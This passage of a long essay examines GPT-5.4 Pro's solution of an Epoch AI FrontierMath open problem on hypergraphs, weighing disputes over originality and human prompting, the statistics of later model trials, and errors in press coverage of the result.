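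The phrase about the content of the solution looks like an answer to this suspicion. The new definition partly supports that answer, because the problem's age and the number of teams that had worked on it were fixed before GPT-5.4 Pro solved it. Epoch AI published the definition afterwards, but the requirement is in a list of criteria for the whole benchmark, and there is no sign that Epoch AI designed it to exclude this problem.

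The raters had also changed. Contributors rated their own problems in the pilot, but an editorial board of three mathematicians reviewed submissions for the relaunch. The board's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* shows how much the lower ratings depend on taste. Bloom, a board member, expects every mathematician to be baffled by the inclusion of some problems. Daniel Litt, also on the board, writes that he doesn't care for some of them but is willing to defer to specialists. Brian, the specialist for the hypergraph problem, cared about it a good deal.

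### The problem and its solution

Epoch AI presented the removal as a judgement on the choice of problem, but it also reflects on the solution, because Epoch AI's categories rate how significant a solution would be. If the problem belongs below the lowest category, any solution, including GPT-5.4 Pro's, adds less to mathematics than Epoch AI supposed when it announced the result in March. To that extent, the critics were right before Epoch AI agreed with them.

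The decision does not concern whether the proof is correct, how hard it was to find or how well it answers the question. The solution answered the question better than the benchmark required, because it proved Brian and Larson's full conjecture and not just a fixed gain over k_n. That difference is large for someone who already cares about H(n), but other mathematicians have little reason to care about it.

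## The dispute over originality and human help

Two objections, if correct, would reduce the credit due to GPT-5.4 Pro for solving the problem. One is that a language model can only recombine what it has read, so its solution contains no new idea. The other is that Barreto and Price did the real work by steering the model to an answer. People argued over both in a Hacker News thread from 24 March 2026, and a reader of Epoch AI's newsletter made the second more sharply.

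### The model as a remixer

The commenter storus called AI "a remixer" that combines known ideas and never has new ones. Storus argued that a language model outputs whatever text is most likely to come next, so anything it writes must resemble something that was already common. Another commenter, kuschku, made a similar argument about programming, saying that on a task only five to ten people have ever tried, a model will repeat their old attempts.

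Brian gives the same figure, five to ten, for serious attempts at the hypergraph problem, so by kuschku's rule GPT-5.4 Pro should have returned Brian and Larson's recursion or Page's construction. Its solution did include the recursion, but as the simplest case of a more general method that improves on it.

Taken literally, storus's argument fails because, as pastel8739 pointed out, a model will repeat a new random string from its prompt. Others in the Hacker News thread replied that copying from a prompt takes no insight, and that people care whether new output is also correct and useful. The serious version of the claim is therefore about whether a model can produce new ideas.

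qnleigh, who writes as a researcher, answered that version. Most research papers also get their results by combining existing ideas, and the combinations can lead to new ideas because a good project teaches people things they didn't expect. If novelty lies on a continuum, then anyone who thinks machines must stop somewhere on it should say where, and what evidence would change their mind. The replies mostly offered great discoveries, such as Newton's work on light or a high-temperature superconductor. qnleigh objected that these were just exceptionally hard research problems. Few working mathematicians would pass such a test either.

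energy123 brought up AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and is famous for one move, its 37th in the second game, that surprised experts. On this account the move was new to people, but the program had met similar ones in the games it generated for its own training. Language models now also learn from large numbers of machine-checked exercises, so they could know methods that no human has published. That may be how GPT-5.4 Pro found its construction. It wouldn't make the construction any less new to Brian.

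slopinthebag wondered whether AI companies secretly pay mathematicians to solve open problems and then train models on the answers, but did not believe this had happened here. There is no evidence for the idea, and it would be odd for a company to pay for a solution to a problem that about ten people knew well.

Another commenter on Hacker News proposed a "new goalpost" for AI, posing a research problem that interests mathematicians. The commenter thought an AI that could both pose and solve such problems would be doing true PhD-level research. wrqvrwvq made the same point as a criticism, and senordevnyc complained that the goalposts kept moving. Posing problems is a real test, but it tests a different ability from solving them, and people routinely get credit for solving problems that others posed. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in a *Nature* feature, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it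 conquer the field?*, that Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, expects humans to go on choosing the problems for a while.

### Old and new parts of the proof

"Remix" describes the proof fairly well. GPT-5.4 Pro reused Brian and Larson's plan of joining small hypergraphs through shared vertices, and the weights in its proof resemble those in their upper bound. Their paper had been public since 2019, so the model may well have been trained on it.

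The new part is using those weights to build a large hypergraph, whereas Brian and Larson had used them to limit how large one can be. Nobody seems to have pointed to an earlier paper that uses the weights to build one.

This kind of borrowing doesn't count against a solution under the rules Epoch AI set in January. Adapting known results in new ways "needs no caveat", because much mathematical research does the same. In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had so far consisted of applying known techniques. It would regard new theory developed to solve a problem as a significant step forward. Castelvecchi likewise wrote in May that AI systems were still mostly rehashing techniques from the literature, including in some of Price and Barreto's earlier Erdős solutions. So people who take AI mathematics seriously largely accept the description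 of AI as a remixer, but they don't think it makes the results worthless.

Brian's comment to Epoch AI weakens the claim to originality a little further, because it shows that an expert had already had some form of the idea. He had wondered whether the AI's approach might be possible, "but it seemed hard to work out". He doesn't say how specific his idea was. The model can't have picked it up from his earlier write-up for Epoch AI, which doesn't mention it.

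With hindsight, the four-block case, with 3 vertices per block and a limit of 12, looks easy to work out.

- With one edge chosen from each of three blocks, the blocks' own vertices use up 9. Three pairs of blocks also count, so each pair can share one vertex.
- With edges from two blocks, their own vertices and the pairs use up 10. Two triples count, so each triple can share one vertex.
- With an edge from only one block, everything so far uses up 9, which leaves 3 vertices for all four blocks to share.

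This takes a few lines of arithmetic and gives the 13 shared vertices of GPT-5.4 Pro's first construction. But someone has to think it is worth doing, and then see that the result can be reused at every scale. The general case, with any number of blocks, also needs an identity for sums of binomial coefficients.

Brian and his colleagues had expected progress to require a conceptual breakthrough. His comment suggests that the concept was within reach but nobody had worked it out in full. EternalFury argued on Hacker News that many problems may be like this, and that a machine could solve them by relentlessly trying known kinds of proof "where humans would go mad trying". Mathematicians usually credit a proof to whoever makes the idea work. By that convention, Brian's earlier thought detracts little from the solution.

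### Clever Hans

A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter objected to the congratulations for Barreto and Price. The reader argued that two "engineers/mathematicians" and the mathematician who had formulated the problem had together found the sequence of prompts that made GPT-5.4 Pro produce a solution. The comment ended, "we are deep into Clever Hans territory if you ask me."

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed, in the early 1900s, to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to its questioners, who tensed slightly as they watched the taps and relaxed when the count reached the right number. The horse stopped tapping when they relaxed. Neither the questioners nor the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, knew that they were giving cues.

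The comparison is therefore not an accusation of cheating. Someone could guide a chatbot to a solution by repeatedly questioning it, encouraging it when an answer looks promising and stopping when one looks right, yet sincerely believe that it got there alone. Price and Barreto's habits make this a reasonable worry. According to Castelvecchi, they routinely feed ChatGPT's solutions back to it and have it find its errors and try again until it reports that the proof looks correct.

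But Pfungst also found that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and here no questioner knew it. Brian and Larson had tried and failed to find a better construction, and Price has no advanced training in mathematics. The prompters could have given away their belief that a better construction existed, but not the construction itself. There is also no sign that Brian took part in the prompting.

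A Hacker News commenter used the same horse comparison to argue more broadly that ChatGPT's mathematics is a parlour trick that convinces only people unfamiliar with what it is doing. This doesn't fit the hypergraph result, because Brian knew the problem better than almost anyone and a computer has checked the lower-bound proof in Lean.

### What the prompters and the model supplied

sublinear complained on Hacker News that the details of human involvement in such results are "always hazy". Others replied that in this case anyone could read the conversation, because Epoch AI had published it. It supports the following division of the work.

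| Part of the work | Supplied by |
|---|---|
| The question, the old recursion, the conjecture and the upper bound | Brian and Larson |
| The task text, with general encouragement to be creative | Barreto and Price, adapting Epoch AI's prompt |
| The four-block construction, a proof that it beats k_n by a fixed factor, and the Python program | GPT-5.4 Pro, in its first answer |
| A link to the 2019 paper and the question of how far the constant could go | Barreto and Price |
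| The construction for any number of blocks and the argument that it reaches the conjectured limit | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| The report, with its source files and code | GPT-5.4 Pro, to Barreto and Price's specifications |

The first row of model work matters most for the Clever Hans objection. GPT-5.4 Pro gave a full answer to Epoch AI's question after a single message, so the prompters had no earlier answer to react to. They replied "Great!" and asked how the construction behaves for large n.

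That first message contained no mathematical hint beyond Epoch AI's own task. It told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of "non-trivial, novel and creative solutions", and closed with a reminder that "this unconditional argument" might need such elements. The message had not earlier asked for an unconditional proof, meaning one that doesn't depend on unproved conjectures, so the phrase seems to be left over from a template. Nearly the same text appears in a prompt that Price had used for a problem about whole numbers, which does ask for an unconditional proof. A commenter copied out that prompt in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a thread started by pr337h4m in April 2026.

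A stock prompt can still help. In the later thread, energy123 wondered whether urging the model to be unconventional had helped, and DeathArrow thought the ban on searching was crucial because the model might otherwise have concluded that the problem couldn't be solved. Some models had given up on open problems in Epoch AI's January trials, but Barreto and Price didn't say in their message that this one was open. If the wording helped, it was probably by keeping the model working on the problem, which is a real but non-mathematical contribution.

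The link to the paper could more plausibly count as human help. Hacker News commenter didibus called it "a pretty big hint" and thought the prompts sounded as if the user already knew the answer. Most of this objection fails because GPT-5.4 Pro had solved the benchmark problem two messages before anyone gave it the link. The confident phrase "show that" came from Epoch AI's task.

For the full conjecture, though, didibus's objection has some merit. The paper gave the model the constant to aim for and an upper-bound proof that uses closely related weights. Before Barreto and Price asked, the model had a construction that beats k_n by about 8% for large n and had not proposed going further. Brian was therefore praising matching bounds that GPT-5.4 Pro reached only after a human question. However, the paper didn't contain the construction needed for this result, and its own authors had not found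 one.

Another commenter, dyauspitr, asked about a solution file and about running updates on how many tokens (units of text) the model had used. The file is part of the prompt that Epoch AI uses in its own trials, and the updates probably are too, but Barreto and Price's prompt has neither.

A transcript of one successful conversation doesn't show whether it was picked from several attempts, and Epoch AI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts that Barreto and Price made. They could also have recognised a success without following the proof, because a laptop can quickly check all 32,768 subsets of the 15 edges that the program returns at n = 15. But picking the best of several attempts works only if the model sometimes produces a correct one. Jaff also got a solution, and Epoch AI later got solutions from other models without any of these prompters, which is hard to explain if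 the prompters were doing the mathematics.

### Credit and authorship

At launch, Epoch AI said that in a typical collaboration the AI would work out examples and a person would generalise them to a complete solution. It promised to assess who did what in any such case. In the hypergraph case, people asked the model for a general solution and it produced one, which fits Epoch AI's decision to label the problem simply "AI".

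Some Hacker News commenters thought this gave the people involved too little credit. utopiah argued that the language model had not solved the problem alone, since people had chosen a task they thought solvable, guided the model and checked its output. wrqvrwvq said the achievement meant something only because humans had posed the problem, worked with the AI and verified the result. famouswaffles replied that research collaborations between humans work the same way. That seems right, and in such a collaboration the person who found the construction and the proof would get most of the credit for them.

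The wording of the official accounts also suggests that the solution was GPT-5.4 Pro's. Epoch AI wrote that Barreto and Price "elicited" the solution. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* calls them the "prompters" and lists GPT-5.4 Pro as the author when it cites the original proof.

Barreto and Price can nevertheless be Brian's co-authors. Epoch AI mentioned no such option for Jaff's later solution, so the offer seems to reward being first. It also resembles Epoch AI's existing rule that organisations buying access to its verifiers must report any success to Epoch AI and the problem's contributor, and share publication rights with both. Those organisations, too, get a share in the publication for obtaining the solution, whatever their part in the mathematics.

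The two have a weak claim to authorship if it depends only on the ideas in the proof, and a better one if it also covers choosing the problem, being the first to get a solution, and asking the question that led to the full conjecture. Pure mathematicians often don't list a supervisor who did that much for a student as an author, though other sciences more often do. Journals have generally refused to list AI systems as authors because a system can't take responsibility for the work. If Brian's paper follows that practice, it won't list GPT-5.4 Pro as an author, and readers will have to learn from the text that it found the construction.

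## What the result showed about AI models

Models from late 2025 had failed on Brian's problem, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved it, as OpenAI announced in March, and three other new models soon did too. This suggests that language models had become better at research mathematics, though a success like this can have other causes. The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel named three in *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective about a later result, OpenAI's disproof of a geometry conjecture in May 2026. A company may have tried many problems until it solved one, the problem may have been unusually easy, or the prompting may have improved.

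Hoel wants companies to show, as a control, that earlier models could not have done the same. In the geometry case, the mathematician Xiao Ma got the disproof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, with little more help than telling it that a disproof existed. Hoel accepts that some older version would fail however people prompted it, but writes, "I have no idea what version that is". Epoch AI had already tried to find that version for the hypergraph problem in March.

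### Failures before the solution

In the January trials, GPT-5.2 Pro failed all three versions of the problem. Gemini 3 Deep Think failed the full version, according to an archived copy of Epoch AI's page. GPT-5.4 Pro's first construction is also two vertices short of the warm-up's target, so GPT-5.2 Pro's failure on the warm-up may be weaker evidence against that model than it seems.

GPT-5.4 Pro's own earlier failure is more awkward. According to Epoch AI, the model solved none of the open problems in a test before its release. Brian's problem was probably among them, since it was in the collection at the time and Epoch AI mentions no exceptions. But Epoch AI didn't list which problems it had tested the model on, and the archived page has only one entry for GPT-5.4 Pro on the full problem, marked "Solved". An earlier entry may have been overwritten, or there may never have been one.

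If the problem was included, the same model failed and then succeeded within weeks, so a better model can't explain the change. Different prompting might explain it. AI Beat's *When an AI Writes the Math Paper* (2026) says Barreto and Price used a workflow they had developed on Erdős problems. Luck could also explain the change, because a model that solves a problem half the time has a 50% chance of failing any single attempt.

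### Epoch AI's trials

After Barreto and Price's success, Epoch AI finished a scaffold, a program that gives each model the task, some tools and a budget. Epoch used it to run each model below on the problem four times. The labels in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does.

| Model | Company | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 2 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 2 of 4 |
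| Opus 4.6 (max) | Anthropic | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 0 of 4 |
| Opus 4.5 (max) | Anthropic | 0 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 0 of 4 |

Epoch AI ran the last three to find out which model was the first able to solve the problem. Epoch also wanted to include Gemini 3 Pro, but Google had already retired it, so there is no direct predecessor to compare with Google's newer model.

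These results are evidence against the idea that the solution took a great many tries. The newer models succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts, and at that rate three attempts would give about an 80% chance of at least one success. The results also make it hard to credit the solution to Barreto and Price's prompting, since the scaffold didn't depend on them.

The case that older models couldn't solve the problem is weaker. If all six models were equally likely to succeed on any attempt, the probability that all five successes in 24 attempts would come from the newer models would be C(12,5)/C(24,5) = 792/42,504, or about 0.019. This is a one-sided Fisher exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of successes and failures. The same calculation for smaller comparisons gives much higher probabilities, and so weaker evidence.

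| Comparison | Newer | Older | Probability if there is no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six models | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.019 |
| The same without Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 5 of 12 | 0 of 8 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.21 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |

The strong result therefore depends on pooling, which treats the models in each group as interchangeable and the attempts as independent. Including Kimi is questionable because it comes from a different company and isn't an earlier version of any of the successful models. A low probability is also evidence only against the hypothesis that all six models are equally good. It would be just as low if GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better than the rest and Opus 4.6 were no better than Opus 4.5. Epoch AI names only the newer models that succeeded, so if it also ran a new model that failed four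 times, 5 of 12 overstates the newer models' success rate.

*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an older Epoch AI analysis of problems with known answers, gives some support for treating models of one generation as a group. It combined 127 runs of many models, sorted into six batches. Together the runs solved 165 of 290 problems, and 140 of those were solved in at least two batches. Epoch AI concluded that models from different companies have similar skills, so if one can solve a problem, another probably can. This similarity also means that solutions from three companies' models amount to fewer than three independent confirmations.

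Four failures in a row are weak evidence about a single model. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time, as Opus 4.6 did in these trials, has a 32% chance of failing four times in a row. At the usual 95% level, 0 of 4 rules out only success rates above 53%. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 had each made eight attempts and succeeded at the same rates, the p-value for the comparison between them would have fallen to 0.038.

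A real difference between the generations of models still seems more likely than not, especially since GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think failed to solve the problem in January. But nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5 can't solve it, as Hoel's control would require.

### What counted as a solution in the trials

"Solved" also means less for the other models than for GPT-5.4 Pro. Their programs passed the verifier's tests, but Epoch AI didn't check whether those models could also prove the general result, as GPT-5.4 Pro did.

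The difference matters because a program can do well at the sizes a laptop can handle without improving k_n by a fixed factor for all large n. For example, putting two copies of the 64-vertex hypergraph for n = 20 from Page's thesis into Brian and Larson's old recursion gives 20 + 64 + 64 = 148 vertices at n = 40, where k_40 is 140. Repeating the step gives 40 + 148 + 148 = 336 vertices at n = 80, where k_80 is 320. The improvement at n = 80 is 5%, more than the 4% that *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* records for every n from 15 on. But it shrinks with each doubling of n, to 3.6% at n = 640, and tends to zero.

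Older results are enough to meet even the requirement at n = 15. Ostrea's program had shown that H(7) = 17, and the old recursion then gives 7 + 17 + 20 = 44 vertices, one more than k_15. A solution patched together this way might well fail at other sizes, but the verifier would catch it only if it tested those sizes. There is no sign that any of the models did this. Epoch AI has published their solutions, but until someone examines them, the five successes are best read as showing only that five programs passed the verifier.

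### Tao's list of weaknesses

The mathematician Terence Tao has argued more broadly that evidence of this kind is usually incomplete. In April he told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In August he wrote in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) that people who announce successes often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help, and how far the existing literature had already covered the problem.

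The hypergraph result comes with a better record of AI failures than most results do. Epoch AI had published its list of problems in advance. According to its change log, the pilot's 14 problems had become 15 by late March, after two additions and one removal. AI had solved one of the 15 by then. In July Epoch AI called this kind of fixed list a "denominator" for AI results, but the list doesn't show how many other problems, if any, Barreto and Price tried with GPT-5.4 Pro. The public record has also been less complete since June, when Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website.

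Solving one problem in 15 also suggests that the problem was an easy one. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of the others before its release, and Epoch AI later decided that this one wasn't notable enough to keep. The solution could still reflect progress, because models that improve gradually should solve the easiest problem on a list first. It is some evidence of what models can do now, but much weaker evidence of how soon they will solve the next problem.

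The amount of computing used is mostly unknown, and Epoch AI's announcement doesn't give a figure for the original conversation. One reader of the published log estimated that Opus 4.6's successful attempt in the scaffold used about 250,000 tokens. By July, Epoch AI was allowing a million tokens of output per attempt. Attempts of this size didn't require the supercomputer search that Epoch AI had worried about at the launch.

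Human help is the weakness that matters least here, since Epoch AI published the whole conversation and then got solutions without the original prompters.

Prior literature is harder to rule out as a source, because a model may draw on papers that the specialists don't know. While setting its record on FrontierMath Tiers 1–4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. According to Epoch AI, the problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Nobody seems to have found a similar paper for the hypergraph problem.

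A different worry, which affects the later trials but not the original solution, is that the models could have looked up GPT-5.4 Pro's answer. The July version of Epoch AI's scaffold has a web search tool, and Math Inc's Lean version of the proof dates from 13 March, before the announcement. Epoch AI hasn't said whether the March scaffold could search the web. If it could, the older models presumably had the same chance to find the answer, but a newer model might have been better at finding it.

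### A benchmark built to meet the objections

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, start from Tao's list and add the lack of comparison between models, which is close to Hoel's complaint. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom chose the 68 conjectures used to test the models. Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no human guidance or internet access, but it can use an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

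Requiring a Lean proof means that a model has to prove the theorem, not just write a program that passes. It also makes the test harder in a way that has little to do with having the right idea, because a model could solve one of the 68 conjectures on paper and still score nothing. The Lean proof for the hypergraph problem has about 6,300 lines, but the one for OpenAI's geometry result has 1.2 million, even though the written proof is 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI, this is mainly because the written proof cites a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

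A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1) resolved none of them. Despite the better design, these figures have the same weakness as the hypergraph trials. If Astra and any one of the other models were equally good, a result of two successes to none would have a probability of 0.25. Pooling the four unsuccessful models gives 2 of 68 against 0 of 272, which would have a probability of about 0.04.

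Repeated attempts on one conjecture are more informative. Adamczewski and Bloom reran GPT-6 Astra less systematically, with larger budgets and varying setups, and it resolved five conjectures at least once.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
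| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on problem 74 cost less than the $300 available to the other four models, each of which failed in its only attempt. Excluding the benchmark attempt that singled the problem out, there were 5 successes in 5 attempts, against 0 in 4 for the other models. That split would have a probability of 1 in 126 if there were no difference between the models. The comparison is imperfect because the setups varied, but it is better evidence of a step in ability between models than anything in the hypergraph trials, and it comes from a problem that Bloom had picked for its difficulty.

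The bottom rows of the table fit Hoel's point about search. If the model had made only one attempt at each, problems 548 and 571 would most likely have been recorded as beyond its ability. Finding the five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", so a list of solved problems reflects the budget as well as the model.

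Tao points to a different kind of controlled test, First Proof, which uses research problems that the contributors have solved but never posted online. Every problem therefore has a solution, which Epoch AI can't guarantee for open problems. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade from expert referees on seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. This shows what the systems of May 2026 could do, but not when AI systems became able to do it, because the test didn't include older models.

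By 29 October, 17 of the benchmark's 68 Erdős conjectures had solutions from any source, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. OpenAI may have got further than Epoch AI's own attempts because of a stronger model, more computing or better prompting, but a count of solved problems can't show which of these was responsible.

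## How the press reported it in English and Spanish

No large news organisation appears to have run its own story on the hypergraph result in March 2026, and nobody seems to have interviewed Brian about it. The coverage came from small technology sites, blogs and automated summaries. These are unreliable on the mathematics, but apart from Epoch AI's own posts they were most of what the public could read about the result. All their quotations from Brian come from the one paragraph he gave Epoch AI, so it is easy to see what they changed.

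### From X to the technology sites

The news began on X, where Greg Burnham of Epoch AI posted that he believed GPT-5.4 Pro had solved one of the open problems, but that the problem's author had not yet confirmed it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also posted about it. By 11 March, Blockchain.News had published an article based on these posts, *GPT-5.4 Pro May Solve FrontierMath Open Problem* (2026).

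Blockchain.News correctly reported that the solution was unconfirmed. It didn't identify the problem or mention Barreto and Price, and it filled most of the article with claims about business. Two of its market forecasts were for 2024 and 2025, which were already over. It also credited OpenAI's o1 model with solving 83% of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, though that score was from a qualifying exam.

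After Brian had confirmed the solution, gentic.news published *GPT-5.4 Pro Reportedly Solves Open Problem in FrontierMath, With Human Verification*, based on a single X post by a user called @kimmonismus. The post contained so little information that the site had to guess what FrontierMath and GPT-5.4 Pro were. It admitted that it didn't know which problem the model had solved, what kind of construction it had found, how Barreto and Price had worked with it or how much they had contributed. Epoch AI's page and the published transcript contain all of these details.

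gentic.news was right to be candid rather than invent details, but it then added an analysis in which the model generates many candidate solutions and people filter them. In the transcript, the model instead gives a full answer to the first message. The site also called the result "unverified", although the article's headline announced that it had been verified. Four hours after publication, the article's counter showed nine views.

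The result probably reached far more people through Hacker News, where a thread on 24 March linked to Epoch AI's page for the problem. Some commenters wrote as if nobody had checked the solution, although Brian's confirmation was near the top of that page. One was ready to believe in AI "assuming this is verified to be correct (not by AI)", and another called the result remarkable "if confirmed independently".

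Other sites then wrote up the thread. AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* summarizes it. Gobea Alcoba's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem!* adds an exclamation mark to the same headline, and AI Minor News' *Shocking Breakthrough* cites that headline as its source. All three omit the hyphen in "GPT-5.4", so they very likely copied the headline from the same place.

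### The wrong problem

Mariano Gobea Alcoba's article, on the programmers' site dev.to, has the most serious errors. Gobea Alcoba writes that GPT-5.4 Pro was working on 3-uniform hypergraphs, in which every edge has exactly three vertices, and on a Ramsey number called R₃(3,3). Brian's problem allows edges of any size and does not involve colouring, which Ramsey numbers require.

By the definition in the article, R₃(3,3) is 3, though Gobea Alcoba describes finding its value as a significant open problem. The article defines it as the smallest number N such that, however the three-element subsets of N points are coloured with two colours, some three of the points have all their three-element subsets in the same colour. Three points have only one three-element subset, which can have only one colour, so three points are enough.

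The first nontrivial case has four points instead of three. Brendan McKay and Stanisław Radziszowski showed in 1991 that the answer in this case is 13.

Gobea Alcoba also attributes three quotations to Epoch AI. According to one, the model's bounds were "previously thought unattainable through current computational methods". None of the three appears in Epoch AI's newsletter announcement, or in the current version or an archived version of its page for the problem. The article then analyses the wording, calling one of the invented phrases "mathematically precise".

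The article warns that the model hadn't completely resolved the problem, but the model had resolved the problem it was given, and Brian had already checked the solution. The article mentions neither Brian nor the people who prompted the model. It reads as if someone had expanded the words "Ramsey" and "hypergraphs" from the title of Epoch AI's page without using the rest of the page. A reader could still easily take it for a careful piece because of its warning, its long explanation of Ramsey theory, and its emphasis that mathematicians must check an AI's proofs.

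According to its last line, the article first appeared in Spanish on mgatc.com, the website of a consultancy that the article advertises. No Spanish-language news outlet appears to have covered the result.

### Lean and the two FrontierMaths

remio's *GPT-5.4 solves its first open math problem from FrontierMath benchmark* at least concerns the right problem. The company behind it sells an AI note-taking assistant. It wrote the article while Brian's confirmation was still pending, and it names H(n) and reports that the new construction matches the growth rate mathematicians had suspected. Most of the other reports leave that out, although it is the strongest part of the result.

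But remio gives the old lower bound as n log₂ n, which is twice the correct value. The account can't be right, because n log₂ n is larger than n ln n, the growth rate the article says mathematicians suspected. At n = 15 the misprinted bound would guarantee more than 58 vertices, but Brian and Larson had proved that there can't be more than 49.

Remio also incorrectly describes how the model worked. It says GPT-5.4 Pro avoided writing a proof in English, searched for constructions in Python and then used Lean to prove the best one correct. The model did use Python, but it wrote an ordinary mathematical proof, and the Lean version came from Math Inc's separate project, *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*.

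This error changes what readers would conclude about the model from the result. If GPT-5.4 Pro had checked its own proof in Lean, nobody would have needed to trust its reasoning, and Brian would have had much less to verify. remio also concluded that the main obstacle to AI in science had been the lack of such a feedback loop. The hypergraph result can't support that conclusion if the Lean step didn't happen.

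remio also confused the open problems with FrontierMath Tiers 1–4, the older benchmark whose answers are known. It describes FrontierMath as 350 unpublished problems and presents the solution as progress on Tier 4. The open problems were a separate collection of about 15, with their statements on a public website. Even for the older benchmark the count is a little high, since Epoch AI gives 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4.

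The names make this mistake easy, and gentic.news made the opposite one, guessing that all of FrontierMath's problems were unsolved. The confusion matters because OpenAI funded the older benchmark, Tiers 1–4, and, according to Epoch AI, has exclusive access to all the problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also has 28 of the Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Brian's hypergraph problem had no existing answer to train on, but someone who thought it came from the older benchmark might reasonably suspect that the model had trained on the answer.

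The same confusion led one site to announce a solution to an unsolved problem before GPT-5.4 Pro's hypergraph solution became public. *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026), which longform.social published on 6 March, refers in its headline to a Tier 4 problem. Epoch AI had written that no model had solved this problem before, but the mathematician who wrote the problem knew the answer.

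### What became of Brian's comment

AI Minor News published its article on 24 March, with a cartoon shark as commentator and a disclaimer that AI had written the text. The site says its operator checks the articles, but it doesn't guarantee their accuracy.

Brian wrote of the AI's approach, "Now I see that it works out perfectly," meaning that an idea he had once considered turned out to fit the problem exactly. AI Minor News reported this as praise for a "perfectly functional" solution, which suggests only that the solution works.

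The site also turned bounds into "boundary value issues", although boundary value problems belong to the study of differential equations. It described a constant-factor improvement as an improvement "with constant coefficients", another term from that field. These substitutions look like the result of translating the text into another language and back. That language may have been Japanese, since the page has a Japanese advertising notice.

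Translation alone doesn't explain another of the site's quotations. According to AI Minor News, the AI's method matched the complexity of upper bounds that people had considered "too intricate to tackle". The phrase seems to combine two of Brian's remarks, that the AI's approach had "seemed hard to work out" and that it mirrors the intricacy of the upper bound. The combined version credits the AI with reaching the upper bound, which Brian and Larson had proved themselves in 2019.

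Both AI Minor News and Gobea Alcoba call the problem longstanding. The word is more an exaggeration than an error, since the problem dates from 2019, but it suggests a famous old problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

### More accurate reports and the missing rating

AI Beat published the best of the longer reports. It quoted most of Brian's comment word for word, described H(n) correctly and gave the improvement as a factor of 26/25 from n = 15 on. That number isn't on Epoch AI's page, so the writer had evidently looked beyond it.

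AI Beat mistakenly applied an estimate of 250,000 tokens for Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.4 Pro's solution and described the figure as "a lot of compute". The estimate came from a Hacker News commenter who was joking about how little computing the problem took, saying that by this measure a piece of routine programming was half as hard as an open problem in mathematics.

AI Beat also described the solution as a Python program, closer to computation than to a traditional proof. GPT-5.4 Pro supplied a proof as well, but the mistake is understandable because Epoch AI's task asked for a program.

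The shortest items often avoided errors. AI Paper Delta got the basic facts right in a few lines, including Brian's confirmation and the plan to publish. So did in-silico's summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel, *AI-Assisted Solution to Hypergraph Ramsey Problem in Combinatorics*. Human Progress, a site that collects encouraging news, reprinted two paragraphs from Epoch AI's newsletter.

Those two paragraphs include a fact that the longer reports left out, Brian's rating of "moderately interesting".

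| Report | Account of the problem | Names Brian | Names Barreto and Price | Gives Brian's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain.News | None | No | No | No |
| gentic.news | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| remio | Right problem, wrong bound | No | No | No |
| AI Minor News | Partly garbled | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Beat | Correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gobea Alcoba | Wrong problem | No | No | No |
| Human Progress | A conjecture from 2019 | Yes | No | Yes |

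The first reports came too early to quote Brian's comment on the solution, but his rating had been public since January, and Epoch AI gave it in the second sentence of its announcement. The sites left it out, though it was the simplest check on their headlines. Someone who read only AI Beat would have learned that Brian found the solution exciting, but not that he expected it to matter mainly to specialists. When Epoch AI dropped the problem in July for lack of notability, that reader might have thought the result had been oversold.

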